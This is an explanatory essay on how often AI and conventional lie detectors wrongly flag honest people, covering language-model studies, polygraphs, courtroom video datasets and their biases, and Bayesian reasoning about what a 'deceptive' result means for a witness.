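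Later models label more statements deceptive. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, asked eight models to judge 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, using three wordings of the question. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 74.5% accuracy under one wording, where it identified 75% of the fakes and called 26% of the genuine reviews deceptive.

For most of the other models the published tables give only accuracy and the share of reviews that the model labelled truthful. Because half the reviews were genuine, that is enough. Accuracy is the average of the honest statements accepted and the lies caught. The share labelled truthful is the average of the honest statements accepted and the lies missed. Added together they give the honest statements accepted plus 50%, so

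false positive rate = 150% − accuracy − share labelled truthful

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was 69.5% accurate and labelled 66.5% of reviews truthful when the instruction simply asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, which gives a false positive rate of 14%. When the instruction first mentioned that the text "might be deceptive or truthful", accuracy fell to 59.5% and the share labelled truthful to 29%, which gives a false positive rate of about 62%. Adding a few words had roughly the same effect as greatly lowering the cut-off for calling a text deceptive, and a lawyer typing a question into a chatbot could cause the same shift without noticing.

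*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 experiments in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, judged recordings of people speaking. The experiments varied the length of the recordings, the proportion of liars and the persona that the model was told to adopt. In one experiment, the model correctly labelled 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, so it called about four in five honest people liars, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an account from Markowitz's university.

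If half the speakers are lying, those two rates give an accuracy of about 53%, almost the same as Bond and DePaulo's figure for people. But the model misclassified honest speakers twice as often as people do.

The 80.5% false positive rate comes from one of the 12 experiments, so it isn't the model's average, but it wasn't an isolated result. In interviews where students were questioned about cheating, the model judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. On one set of interviews that people judge correctly over 70% of the time, the model's accuracy dropped to 15.9% when the proportion of liars was realistic. When people talked about their friends, though, the model labelled 71.7% of statements truthful, with an accuracy of 57.7%. If half of those speakers were honest, the formula above gives a false positive rate of about 21%.

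Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) repeated the exercise with four others, including the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models judged 700 written statements and transcripts: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, courtroom testimony and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Each instruction summarised one of seven psychological theories of lying, and in half of the runs the model also received passages from that theory's main publications.

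The passages barely changed accuracy, which was 54.6% without them and 54.5% with them. Without them, the models caught 43.8% of lies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of honest statements, close to the human figures of 47% and 39%. However, the false positive rate varied greatly with the choice of theory.

| Theory in the instruction | What is supposed to mark a lie | Honest statements labelled deceptive | Lies labelled deceptive |
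|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | Little in the words themselves; most people are honest, and outside evidence exposes liars | 11.3% | 12.8% |
| Information manipulation theory | Omission, evasion, vagueness | 32.4% | 31.0% |
| Four-factor theory | Arousal, emotion, mental effort, attempts at self-control | 40.3% | 43.8% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | Strategic adjustment during a conversation | 41.7% | 40.1% |
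| Ekman's leakage approach | Emotions that slip out | 42.4% | 46.9% |
| Details and complications | Few details, few complications | 45.2% | 64.6% |
| Verifiability approach | Few details that anyone could check | 60.6% | 78.3% |

Markowitz and Levine argue that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when they had no evidence either way, but no new information about who was lying. The table mostly supports this, although the two approaches that look for missing detail did separate liars from honest speakers by 18 or 19 points. The other rows probably make the models look slightly worse than they were. The cheating interviews supplied 156 of the 416 honest statements but only 23 of the 284 lies, and under most of the theories the models labelled a majority of the students in those interviews deceptive, which raises the false positive figures.

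Those interviews also most resemble a defendant's testimony, since the speaker is denying an accusation. The models wrongly flagged 1% of genuine hotel reviews when given the instruction based on interpersonal deception theory and no added passages. With the same instruction, they flagged 75% of the truthful students in one set of the cheating interviews. The false positive rate on reviews would not have indicated those students' risk of being wrongly flagged.

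Overall accuracy can also mislead here, because 59% of the 700 statements were honest. A program that always answered "truthful" would have been right more often than the models were on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and also labelled the most statements truthful. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better on this task.

Other studies do not make the false positive rate clear. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, shown a few labelled examples before each test, was 79.6% accurate on transcripts of real trials, 74.5% on hotel reviews and 55.7% on talk about friends. The main results give accuracy and F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases, but not the share of honest speakers that each system flagged. Since the trial clips were almost evenly divided between truthful and deceptive, GPT-4o's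 false positive rate on them could be as high as 41%.

Video did not reliably help systems detect lies. A conventional neural network given only the video scored 82% on the trial clips and 54% on clips of people describing friends. Without a transcript, two large models that accept video did no better than chance on the trial clips.

### The polygraph dispute

The polygraph has been studied for much longer, and its supporters and critics still disagree about what the research shows. Much of the disagreement concerns the comparison question test, in which the examiner asks about the crime ("Did you murder your wife?") and about something broader, such as whether the examinee has ever hurt anyone. The examiner hints that answering yes to the broader question would look bad, so almost everyone says no. In theory, an innocent person reacts more strongly to the broader question, because that is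 the one they are lying about, while a guilty person reacts more strongly to the question about the crime.

*The Polygraph*, a podcast debate from the British security research centre CREST, presents both sides. Aldert Vrij, a psychologist, recalls a 2006 conference where the leading researchers of the two camps were due to have dinner together. Gershon Ben-Shakhar, whose research supports a different kind of test, saw Charles Honts, the best-known defender of the comparison question test, in the hotel lobby and left.

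Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist who helped bring polygraph testing of sex offenders to Britain, says in the debate that the National Research Council found tests about a single known incident to be 80% to 90% accurate. Vrij objects that practitioners also quote those figures for vaguer tests, such as asking an offender on parole whether he has done anything worrying in the past three months. In those tests, the examinee may honestly deny the specific things the examiner thinks to ask about, or may not consider what he did to be wrong.

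Even for single incidents, accuracy figures of 80% to 90% are easy to misread. The National Research Council's median figures, 0.86 for laboratory studies and 0.89 for field studies, measure how often a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen honest person, not how many people the test classifies correctly. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the cut-off makes both errors equally common, a test with a figure of 0.86 would classify 78% of each group correctly, so about 22 in 100 honest people would fail.

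False positives are probably more common than missed lies, though. Verschuere (2024), in *Lie Detection*, concludes from the research that the polygraph beats chance but errs often, particularly by accusing honest people. The test's design makes this likely, since being asked whether you killed your wife can alarm you even if you are innocent. If the test were 85% accurate on 50 liars and 50 honest people, and two-thirds of its 15 errors were false positives, 10 of the honest people would fail, a false positive rate of 20%.

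Examiners often report far better results. In a Belgian murder trial, a police polygrapher told the court that the test was 92% to 97% accurate. Another Belgian examiner told Verschuere that he could remember one mistake in hundreds of tests. Examiners like these seldom learn whether a suspect was lying. If a suspect fails and then confesses, the examiner can count a success, but if an innocent suspect fails and keeps denying the crime, nothing shows that the test was wrong. Studies that use confessions to establish who was lying miss these errors too, which makes false positives in particular look rare.

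The concealed information test, the alternative that Ben-Shakhar championed and that Vrij calls the best polygraph test available, checks whether a suspect recognizes details of the crime. For example, the examiner lists six places where a body might have been found and checks whether the suspect reacts most strongly to the right one. An innocent person who doesn't know the answer has a one in six chance of doing so by accident. With two such questions the chance is 1 in 36, just under 3%, and each further question divides it by six again. Examiners can therefore calculate the false positive rate before testing anybody, which is rarely possible. The calculation fails if an innocent suspect has learned the details from a newspaper or the police, or if one of the options would stand out to anyone. The test also needs a crime with details that only the culprit would know, so examiners often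 use the comparison question test instead.

Scoring software gives the same polygraph chart the same score each time, but it doesn't remove bias the examiner introduced during the test. Vrij cites research showing that an examiner who thinks the suspect is guilty emphasizes the questions about the crime more, which makes a failed test more likely. This emphasis affects the heart rate and sweating recorded on the chart, so the software can't distinguish an honest suspect whom the examiner has frightened from a guilty one.

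Some automatic scoring systems, such as Heo and Hwang's, are designed to return inconclusive results, and developers do not all count these in the same way. If 72 of 100 honest examinees pass, 8 fail and 20 get an inconclusive result, the false positive rate is 8% with the inconclusive results included and 10% without them. Leaving them out can also make accuracy look higher than a person about to take the test should expect.

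### Voices and eyes

Verschuere reports that studies of Layered Voice Analysis, a program that American police use widely, consistently find it no better than chance. Its maker, the Israeli company Nemesysco, cites research on its website to support the program but leaves out a key finding of that research, that the program's built-in lie detector performed at chance.

A lie detector that performs at chance flags honest people and liars equally often, whether that is 5% of each or 90%, so its false positive rate need not be 50%. The National Institute of Justice's 2008 article describes a field test that measured both rates. Researchers asked people who had just arrived at an Oklahoma jail about recent drug use, ran two popular voice programs on the answers and checked them against urine samples. The programs flagged 15% of the people who had lied and 8.5% of those who had told the truth.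 A police force that saw only the 8.5% figure might think the software was good at avoiding false accusations, when it rarely flagged anybody. Any innocent suspect it did flag would have been picked out almost at random.

The polygraph's record, good or bad, does not show how accurate eye trackers are. EyeDetect measures different things in a different kind of interview, and Verschuere describes the polygraph as the only popular lie test with a substantial body of data behind it. He also notes that companies selling lie tests often do not validate their products, which lets them wait for other people's studies and embrace the favourable ones. A developer's accuracy figure for an eye tracker, like any other, needs to be converted into a false positive rate. An accuracy of 85% in an even mix of liars and honest people allows a false positive rate of up to 30%, and only results for honest people,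 from testers with no stake in the product, can give a more precise figure. Those honest people should also resemble the ones a court would test. EyeDetect treats signs of mental effort as signs of lying, but an honest witness who is tired or reading the questions in a second language is also making an effort.

The picture test that Celniak and colleagues studied is meant to detect recognition instead, so the arithmetic and the weakness of the concealed information test both apply to it. A witness with nothing to hide may recognise the right picture after walking past the crime scene or seeing a photograph of the weapon on the news.

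## Do published results hold for real testimony?

The error rates reported so far come mostly from studies of hotel reviews, staged crimes and students who denied cheating at a game. Several teams report accuracy above 90% for video lie detectors tested on footage of real trials, but those results all come from one small collection of clips. Detectors are much less accurate on speakers and settings that were not in their training data.

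### The courtroom benchmark

*Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015) presented the clips that other researchers call the Real-life Trial dataset. Rada Mihalcea's group gathered them from public sources, looking for footage in which the speaker's face was visible and the voice clear. The dataset has 121 clips of 56 speakers, with 61 clips labelled deceptive and 60 truthful. The clips average 28 seconds, so the whole collection runs for less than an hour.

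The labels come mainly from how the cases ended. Clips of convicted defendants count as lies, as does testimony in favour of a guilty defendant. Testimony that police investigations confirmed counts as truthful, as do statements by exonerated people and some guilty suspects' answers about facts that police had verified. The first system trained on these labels was 60% to 75% accurate, and it relied on people to code the speakers' expressions and gestures.

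A verdict decides whether someone committed a crime, so it doesn't show whether a particular half-minute of testimony was a lie. Several of the same researchers acknowledge this in a later paper, *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data* (Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues), and therefore classify whole people instead of clips. However, they still label people based on verdicts, so a wrong verdict produces a wrong label.

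Even if every verdict were correct, the two groups of speakers would differ in more than honesty. Many of the speakers labeled deceptive are defendants answering an accusation, and many of those labeled truthful are witnesses describing what they saw. Şen and colleagues found that "not" was the word most typical of deceptive speakers, and "no" and "never" were also on the list. They explain that deceptive speakers concentrate on denying accusations while truthful ones recount events. But innocent defendants also deny accusations. Software that has learned to associate denial with lying would probably flag them too, and they are the people a court most needs to protect.

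The best examples in this collection of innocent people denying a charge in court are defendants who were acquitted. The clips of exonerated people come from the website of the Innocence Project, an American organisation that works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, and someone describing a wrongful conviction there is in a very different position from someone on trial.

### Recognising people instead of lies

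Clips of women in the collection are also labeled "lie" more often than clips of men. Mambreyan's *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection* reports that 64.5% of the 76 clips of women carry that label, compared with 26.7% of the 45 clips of men. A program that called every woman a liar and every man honest would therefore classify 82 of the 121 clips correctly, or 68%. It would also misjudge all 27 honest clips of women, a false positive rate of 100% for women and 45% overall.

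Mambreyan, Punskaya and Gunes (2022) built a version of this program for *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*. They trained software only to guess a speaker's sex from the video, then counted "female" as "lie". It was 64.6% accurate, while software trained on the truth and lie labels, using the same measurements of movement, was 57.4% accurate. The normally trained software was better at ranking lies above truths. It was also more accurate when both versions used hand-coded facial expressions, at 72% to 78% against 60% to 65%. Detectors therefore pick up something besides sex from these clips. But when the researchers applied leading techniques to a dataset without the imbalance, the results were no better than chance.

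A detector can also classify clips correctly by recognising individual speakers. Camara, Maul and colleagues (2022), in *Can lies be faked?*, kept the 110 clips that were clear enough for video analysis and found that one person appeared in 21 of them. Wu, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Deception Detection in Videos*, warned that all of a person's clips often carry the same label, truthful or deceptive. If ten clips of a convicted defendant are in the training data and an eleventh is in the test, the software can get the eleventh right by matching the face, without learning anything about lying. This doesn't help in court, where the software will never have seen the witness before.

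The remedy is to put all of a speaker's clips in either the training set or the test set, but not every team has done so. Şen and colleagues identify two published results, 84% and 97%, that appear to come from tests on people who were also in the training data. Camara and colleagues list video-only results on this dataset that range from 57.4% to 100%. Teams also discard different clips, which makes the figures hard to compare. The highest figures are the least likely to hold for new speakers.

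Şen and colleagues avoided the problem by testing on one person at a time and training on everyone else. Their best system was 83% accurate, again with people coding the expressions by hand. The fully automatic version was right about 43 of 59 people, or 73%. It would have been right about 35 if it had called everyone truthful. Poor recordings caused part of the drop in accuracy. The speech recognition software made about six errors for every ten words spoken and recognised nothing in ten clips.

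They also report that three human viewers averaged 72% when they watched the full videos. But all the published human scores are multiples of one-thirteenth, which suggests they cover only 13 of the 59 people. In the 2015 study, viewers who saw the full videos correctly judged 54% to 60% of the clips.

### From "almost 90 percent" to 87.82%

The best-known claim based on the trial clips concerns the 2017 system by Wu and colleagues, which combined facial movements, voice and words. Vice reported that it was "almost 90 percent accurate" and wrongly said that the clips showed actors. The reported accuracy came from a score of 0.877, which is the area under a curve that plots the share of flagged clips that are lies against the share of all lies that are flagged, as the cut-off changes. Guessing would score about 0.52 on these clips. A score of 0.877 means that the system ranked most lies above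 most truths, but it doesn't determine the accuracy or the false positive rate at any particular cut-off. Wu and colleagues tested the system on speakers it had not been trained on, so their result is more trustworthy than some higher ones published later.

Part of their system looked for what they called micro-expressions, such as a brief frown, which supposedly betray emotions a speaker wants to hide. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) describes why these are of limited use outside a laboratory. They occur in both honest and deceptive reactions, are too rare and variable to rely on, and usually take 100 to 200 video frames a second to detect, while an ordinary camera records 30 to 60.

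*DecepGPT* reports one of the highest recent results on the trial clips, 87.82%, compared with 86.70% for an earlier system. Its description of this test does not state whether the same speakers appear in training and testing. The paper also reports a harder test with three other collections: a British comedy show in which guests tell true and false stories, volunteers describing pictures, and volunteers describing people they like or dislike. The researchers trained the system on two collections and tested it on the third, with an average accuracy of 60.11% over the three combinations.

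The drop from 88% to 60% combines two effects, because the harder test also left out the trial clips. When the researchers trained and tested the model within each of the other three collections, it averaged 66%, so moving to unfamiliar material accounts for about six points of the drop. The other 22 points are the gap between the trial clips and the other collections. Lies in court might be easier to detect because liars there have more to fear, or the trial clips might offer the model more shortcuts.

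Tests of detectors that were not trained on the trial clips favour the second explanation. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on lies told in laboratories and tested them on the trial clips, where accuracy ranged from 44% to 69%. Labelling every woman a liar would be about as accurate as the best of these results. Their best method averaged 59.69% across all the combinations of datasets they tried. *DeceptionX*, tested in the same way as DecepGPT, averaged 57.04%.

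Two public contests have encouraged other teams to improve on these results. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which teams trained their systems on the trial clips and two laboratory collections, then tested them on recordings from elsewhere. The best of 21 teams scored 62.4%. The second contest added game-show footage to the training material, and *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner scored 71.35%. The winning system turned facial measurements into written descriptions and used a large language model to interpret them.

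The winner may have found something useful, since it scored almost 14 points higher than the runner-up. The runner-up's 57.62% is less impressive than it seems. The team's other scores imply that the lies it correctly flagged made up under 2% of all the clips, so it probably called nearly every clip truthful. Together, the two teams' scores also show that the winner must have wrongly flagged at least 18% of the honest clips as lies.

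General-purpose models do not close the gap without special training. *DeceptionX* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was 62% accurate on the British comedy show and 52% to 53% on the two laboratory collections. Newer models may do better.

### What changes in the witness box

Testimony differs from all of these recordings in ways that should make honest people harder to recognise. Lin and colleagues summarise older research suggesting that liars tend to give fewer details, correct themselves less often and sound more tense. An honest witness can behave the same way at a trial. If she has told the story to the police and again to a lawyer, and has reread her statement that morning, she will make few slips that need correcting. If the trial takes place two years after the events, she will have forgotten many details. Lawyers in cross-examination often want a yes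 or a no, which leaves no room for the details she does remember, and being publicly accused of lying would make almost anyone tense.

No study described here has measured how much each of these conditions adds to the false positive rate. In Markowitz and Levine's tests of language models, the two instructions to look for missing detail produced the highest false positive rates, which gives some idea of the danger.

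The lies in research collections also differ from those in court. People in the collections make things up, for example by describing a picture they haven't seen or claiming to like someone they dislike. A witness can mislead a jury using only true sentences. She could describe a quarrel accurately but leave out that she owed the victim money. A detector trained on invented statements has had no examples of this, and it isn't clear how to label her answer. Camara and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a television game in which celebrities describe a hidden object. The original labels marked every unclear segment as deceptive, so 82% of the segments counted as lies. Camara and colleagues instead gave each whole round a single label, although a round can contain both true and false descriptions.

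Researchers disagree about how high stakes affect lie detection. A theory associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman holds that guilt and fear show in a liar's face and voice, so lies told in court should be easier to detect than lies told in a game. The theory does not account for honest defendants, who also have plenty to fear. Camara and colleagues tested whether the difference in stakes affects software's accuracy. A network trained on the television game classified the trial clips more accurately than it classified other rounds of the game, which suggests that low-stakes lies have some use as training material. But a detector trained on both the game and the trial clips was less accurate on trials than one trained on the trial clips alone. The game supplied only 93 videos, and one person appeared in 34 of them, so neither result is strong evidence.

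Defendants also have a motive to beat the test and months to prepare, unlike laboratory volunteers. Şen and colleagues note that offenders can deceive both the polygraph and its examiners. When they succeed, the detection rate falls, so a published figure from unprepared volunteers would overstate how many liars a court would catch. A "truthful" label also becomes less informative, which matters most when the defendant chooses whether to offer the result. An honest person who tries to control her face or voice for fear of failing may look less natural, which could raise the false positive rate.

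### Who gets wrongly flagged

The false positive rate for one group can be much higher than the overall rate. There is little evidence on this, mainly because researchers usually publish a single accuracy figure for everyone.

The best-documented bias concerns sex. A detector that learned the imbalance between the sexes in the trial clips would accuse honest women more often than honest men. Mambreyan and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Bag-of-Lies, a dataset of volunteers describing pictures. Their work shows that training on such data can produce this error, but not how often any product on the market makes it.

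*DecepGPT* includes a cross-cultural test on 1,695 clips from the American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of a television show in which contestants pretend to have someone else's profession. The model averaged 62.58% accuracy when training and test clips came from the same country and 57.69% when they came from different ones. Two-thirds of the clips in every country are lies, so a program that called everybody a liar would have scored 67%. The comparison is therefore little help in determining which country's honest speakers the model accuses more.

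It does suggest how such a difference could arise. The model relied mostly on the picture for Americans and on the sound for Vietnamese speakers, among whom long pauses were prominent. If people in one country pause more in ordinary speech, a detector trained elsewhere could mistake their pauses for signs of lying. This possibility still needs testing, because there were only 66 Vietnamese clips and 51 Bulgarian ones.

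The evidence for text systems is even narrower. In the systematic review *Deception detection with machine learning*, 75% of the studies that use language concern English. A witness who testifies in a second language may use simpler sentences and hesitate more. If she testifies through an interpreter, the software scores the interpreter's words, just as Veripol scored text written by police officers.

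The data for studying race exist, at least on a small scale. MU3D, the collection in which people describe someone they like or dislike, has 20 speakers each from four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men), and each speaker tells two truths and two lies. Researchers could use it to calculate a false positive rate for each group, but *DecepGPT* and *DeceptionX* both report only combined results on it. Skin colour may matter more directly for systems that read a person's pulse from tiny colour changes in the face. Zhu and colleagues, whose contest paired this technique with lie detection, list differences in skin tone among the reasons it becomes unreliable outside controlled conditions.

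None of these studies gives a false positive rate for autistic people or for people with trauma. The concern is that truthful people in both groups may show the cues used to detect lies. The ten behaviours that *DecepGPT* analyses include gaze aversion, long pauses, filler words and changes of pitch. Many autistic people avoid eye contact whether or not they are lying, and a traumatised witness may fall silent or lose track of what they were saying when describing an assault. Courts that hear asylum claims and sexual offence cases would often meet such witnesses.

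### Two systems outside the laboratory

Veripol's developers had reported an accuracy of about 91% when the Spanish police adopted it. A single reviewer had labelled the training reports, so the figure measured how often the software agreed with him. If he tended to disbelieve a certain kind of victim, software that copied this habit would have scored higher.

False reports were also probably much more common in Veripol's training data than among the reports police later ran through it. Just over half of the training reports were labelled false, but police concluded that under 5% of the complaints they ran through the system in 2019 were false. Police surely missed some false complaints, but probably not enough to bring the share close to half.

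The police could not learn from ordinary use how many honest people Veripol flagged. If an officer questions an honest complainant again because of a flag, and she withdraws her report to end the interview, the file records a false report caught by the software. Nobody could easily count these mistakes by the time the police dropped Veripol. Polygraph records that rely on confessions have the same problem.

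iBorderCtrl, a research project that the European Union funded from 2016 to 2019, tried out a lie detector for travellers. An animated border guard asked questions through a webcam, for example about the contents of a suitcase, and software descended from Silent Talker scored the traveller's face for deception. In an early test about 30 volunteers acted out honest or deceptive travellers, and the software was right roughly three times in four. The project then ran pilots with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

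Its developers had large amounts of data, but from few people. In a related study of whether men and women give off different cues, Crockett and O'Shea collected 86,584 data points, each summarising one second of a volunteer's behaviour in a role-play. Each volunteer supplied many of these data points, which increases the danger of testing the software on people whose data it was trained on. The volunteers had also been told whether to lie or be honest, and had no journey or asylum claim at stake.

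In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept took the test at Hungary's border with Serbia and answered 16 questions honestly. The system judged four answers to be lies. One person's result can't establish an error rate, but it shows how errors accumulate over an interview. If software wrongly flagged one honest answer in four, and each error were independent, an honest traveller would get through 16 questions without a flag about once in 100 attempts, and a witness under cross-examination may have to answer several hundred questions.

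## What does a "deceptive" result prove about one witness?

Suppose the detector shows "deceptive" after the witness says she was at home on the night of the burglary. How much a juror should doubt her depends on how often the detector flags liars, how often it flags honest people, and how likely the juror already thought it was that she was lying. The detector's maker could measure the first two, but the juror has to supply the third.

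### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A 10% suspicion that the witness is lying means odds of 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The rule is

odds of lying after the result = odds of lying before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the speaker lies than if the speaker is honest. For a "deceptive" label,

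likelihood ratio = detection rate ÷ false positive rate

Loconte and colleagues found a pooled accuracy of 74.4% for software that detects lies in text. If we assume the software is equally accurate for lies and truths, it flags 74.4% of liars and 25.6% of honest people. A "deceptive" result is therefore about 2.9 times as likely for a liar as for an honest witness. For a juror who already saw a 10% chance that the witness was lying, the result raises the odds from 1/9 to about 0.32, which is a probability of about 24%.

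Counting people gives the same answer. If 100 of 1,000 witnesses lie, the detector flags about 74 of the liars and 230 of the 900 honest witnesses. Of the 304 flagged witnesses, 74, or 24%, are lying. Most flagged witnesses are honest because honest witnesses outnumber liars nine to one.

The table applies the rule to three starting points. Its last column uses a much weaker detector, which flags 86% of lies but also 80% of truths.

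| Suspicion of lying before the test | After "deceptive" (ratio 2.9) | After "truthful" from the same detector | After "deceptive" from the weaker detector (ratio 1.07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 4% | 11% |
| 50% | 74% | 26% | 52% |
| 80% | 92% | 58% | 81% |

The weaker detector's figures are the ones Higley reported for Gemini 1.5 Flash in one experiment. It catches more lies than the 74.4% detector, but its flag is almost useless as evidence because it flags nearly everyone.

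Forensic scientists use the same ratio for physical evidence. Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, a primer for European lawyers, work through a burglary in which someone smashed a shop window with a hammer. Glass on the suspect's clothes is about 2,000 times more probable if he broke the window than if he had nothing to do with it. The figure for DNA on the hammer's handle is about 400. A ratio of 1 would leave the two accounts as probable as before.

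By that standard, 2.9 is tiny. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), guidance for experts in England and Wales, includes a scale for ratios based on limited data. If the ratio is between about 1 and 3, the expert should report that the observations do not help to decide between the two accounts, though ratios near the boundary require judgement. The Regulator wrote the scale for forensic science, so it offers only a comparison for lie detectors. Its strictness seems reasonable when the data are thin, because the true ratio could easily be 1.5, which would move a juror from 50% to only 60%, while a ratio of 2.9 would move the juror to 74%.

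### Which ratio applies to her?

A detector's overall accuracy does not determine its likelihood ratio. In the earlier example of 100 honest and 100 lying speakers, both cut-offs gave 69% accuracy. The high cut-off flagged 50 liars and 12 honest speakers, a likelihood ratio of 4.2. The low one flagged 88 liars and 50 honest speakers, a ratio of 1.8. Raising the cut-off therefore makes each flag stronger evidence of lying.

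The label also doesn't show how close the score was to the cut-off. The ratio of 2.9 is an average over everyone the detector flags, including people with extreme scores. If the scores of liars and honest people follow bell curves of equal width, a score barely above the 74.4% detector's cut-off is about as common among honest people as among liars. A witness with that score gets the same label as someone with a far higher one, even though her result is almost no evidence that she lied.

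The weight of a "deceptive" result also depends on which honest people the witness is compared with. Champod and colleagues explain that gunshot residue on a suspect's hands means little until an expert compares two accounts, such as firing the gun and standing close to someone who did. For a lie detector, the two accounts may be that the witness is lying and that she is honest but terrified. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people who belong to stigmatised groups, or whom others believe guilty, may react like liars on a polygraph. If a detector flagged half of honest witnesses in her position, instead of 25.6%, the ratio would fall from 2.9 to 1.5.

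These ratios are meaningful only if researchers knew who was lying when they measured the error rates. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2024) defend this point in *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research*, part of a dispute over a proposal by Asonov and colleagues to train software on polygraph examiners' conclusions. Asonov and colleagues had replied that they found and corrected 30 problematic conclusions among their 2,094 recordings. Kotsoglou and Biedermann answer that a second examiner can only agree or disagree with the first, so the truth remains unknown.

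The effect on the ratio can be large. Suppose examiners are right about 80% of liars and 80% of honest people, and software matches the examiners' labels 74.4% of the time without learning anything else about lying. It would flag about 65% of liars and 35% of honest people, a ratio of 1.8. Testing it against the examiners' labels would give a ratio of 2.9.

### Nobody knows how many witnesses lie

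The starting suspicion is even harder to measure. Finding the base rate of lying in court would require knowing which statements were lies in a large sample of testimony, and verdicts don't establish that. Experiments can't provide the rate either, because the experimenters decide how many volunteers will lie.

It is also unclear which group's base rate the court should use. The woman who gives the alibi is a witness, but she is also an alibi witness, perhaps the defendant's sister, and someone being questioned about one particular evening. Each of these groups probably contains a different share of liars.

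A base rate can conflict with a defendant's presumption of innocence. If he denies the crime and knows whether he committed it, the probability that he is lying equals the probability that he is guilty. A developer might set the base rate at 80% because courts convict most defendants. The software would then count his being on trial as evidence against him before anyone had testified.

So the starting point has to come from the judge or juror, who has heard the rest of the evidence. Champod and colleagues tell experts to give only the probability of their findings under each account, and to leave the probability of the accounts to the court. The Regulator's guidance gives the same advice, partly because the expert lacks much of the relevant information. An expert presenting a lie detector result could therefore say that a "deceptive" label is about three times as likely from a liar as from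 an honest person, and could perhaps show jurors a table of starting points like the one above. Two jurors who accepted the same ratio might still correctly calculate a 24% and a 92% chance that the witness was lying, because they started from different probabilities.

### Reading "82% deceptive"

A score like the witness's 82% only shows how closely her answer resembles the lies the system was trained on.

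Suppose the developers had checked that 82% of test statements with this score were lies. The figure would then be a probability of lying, but only for people like those in the test data, with the same share of liars. If half of the test statements were lies, the likelihood ratio would be 4.6, meaning that a lie was 4.6 times as likely as a true statement to get this score. A juror who had put the chance that the witness was lying at 10% should then raise it to 34%.

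Of the reports used to train Veripol, 52% were labeled "false", but official statistics suggested that only one report in 25 was false. If Veripol's scores had been probabilities that assumed the share of false reports in its training data, a score of 82% would have meant about a 15% chance that a report was false in a population with the official rate.

Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, describes the general mistake as treating the likelihood ratio as the final odds. People who do this assume, usually without noticing, that the two accounts were equally likely before the evidence came in. A related mistake is to conclude that 82% of people who fail a test are liars because 82% of liars fail it.

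### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's best-known example shows how far apart those two percentages can be. In it, a polygraph programme tests 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. The example assumes a more accurate test than the research supports, one that would score a randomly chosen spy higher than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times in ten.

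| | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Cut-off set to spare loyal staff | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

At the first setting, 80% of the spies fail, but only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. At the second, a failed test has a likelihood ratio of about 51, far above 2.9, yet 95% of those who fail are still loyal. This setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, while passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

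Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate one for patients who test positive. The National Research Council noted that the polygraph has no such follow-up test, and concluded that a failed screening test should at most prompt an investigation. Jurors can't investigate, and by the time they see a "deceptive" result, the evidence is nearly complete.

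Lying in court is surely more common than spying in a government laboratory, so the figures do not apply directly. They apply most closely if a court tests every witness, including the clerk who confirms a date and the technician whose results nobody disputes. Testing such witnesses would produce false accusations and detect hardly any lies.

### Many witnesses, many attempts

The chance of at least one false flag also grows with the number of witnesses. If a detector has a false positive rate of 5% and ten honest witnesses testify, the chance that it flags at least one of them is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With the 25.6% false positive rate of the main example, the chance is about 95%. Keeping that chance down to 5% would take a false positive rate of about 0.5%.

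These figures assume that errors are independent, which may not hold in a courtroom. Poor lighting or a hostile cross-examiner could affect several witnesses at once. Shared causes like these leave the average number of false flags the same, but they make it more likely that a trial has none. They also make it more likely that several honest witnesses for the same side are falsely flagged together, which a jury could easily mistake for a conspiracy.

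Repeated testing of one person creates the opposite problem, because a liar can keep trying until he passes. If the detection rate is 74.4%, a liar who takes three independent tests fails all of them about 41% of the time, so about 59% of the time he has at least one passing result to show the court.

An honest person who takes three tests has about a 98% chance of passing at least one, so a pass picked from three attempts is still evidence of honesty, but much weaker evidence than it seems. If the defendant took a single test and had to disclose the result, "truthful" would be 2.9 times as likely from an honest person as from a liar. That ratio falls to 1.7 for the best of three tests and to under 1.1 for the best of ten. Jurors who see one certificate and don't know how many tests came before it cannot tell which ratio applies. The prosecution could use repeated tests in the same way, since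 an honest witness who takes three has a 59% chance of failing at least one.

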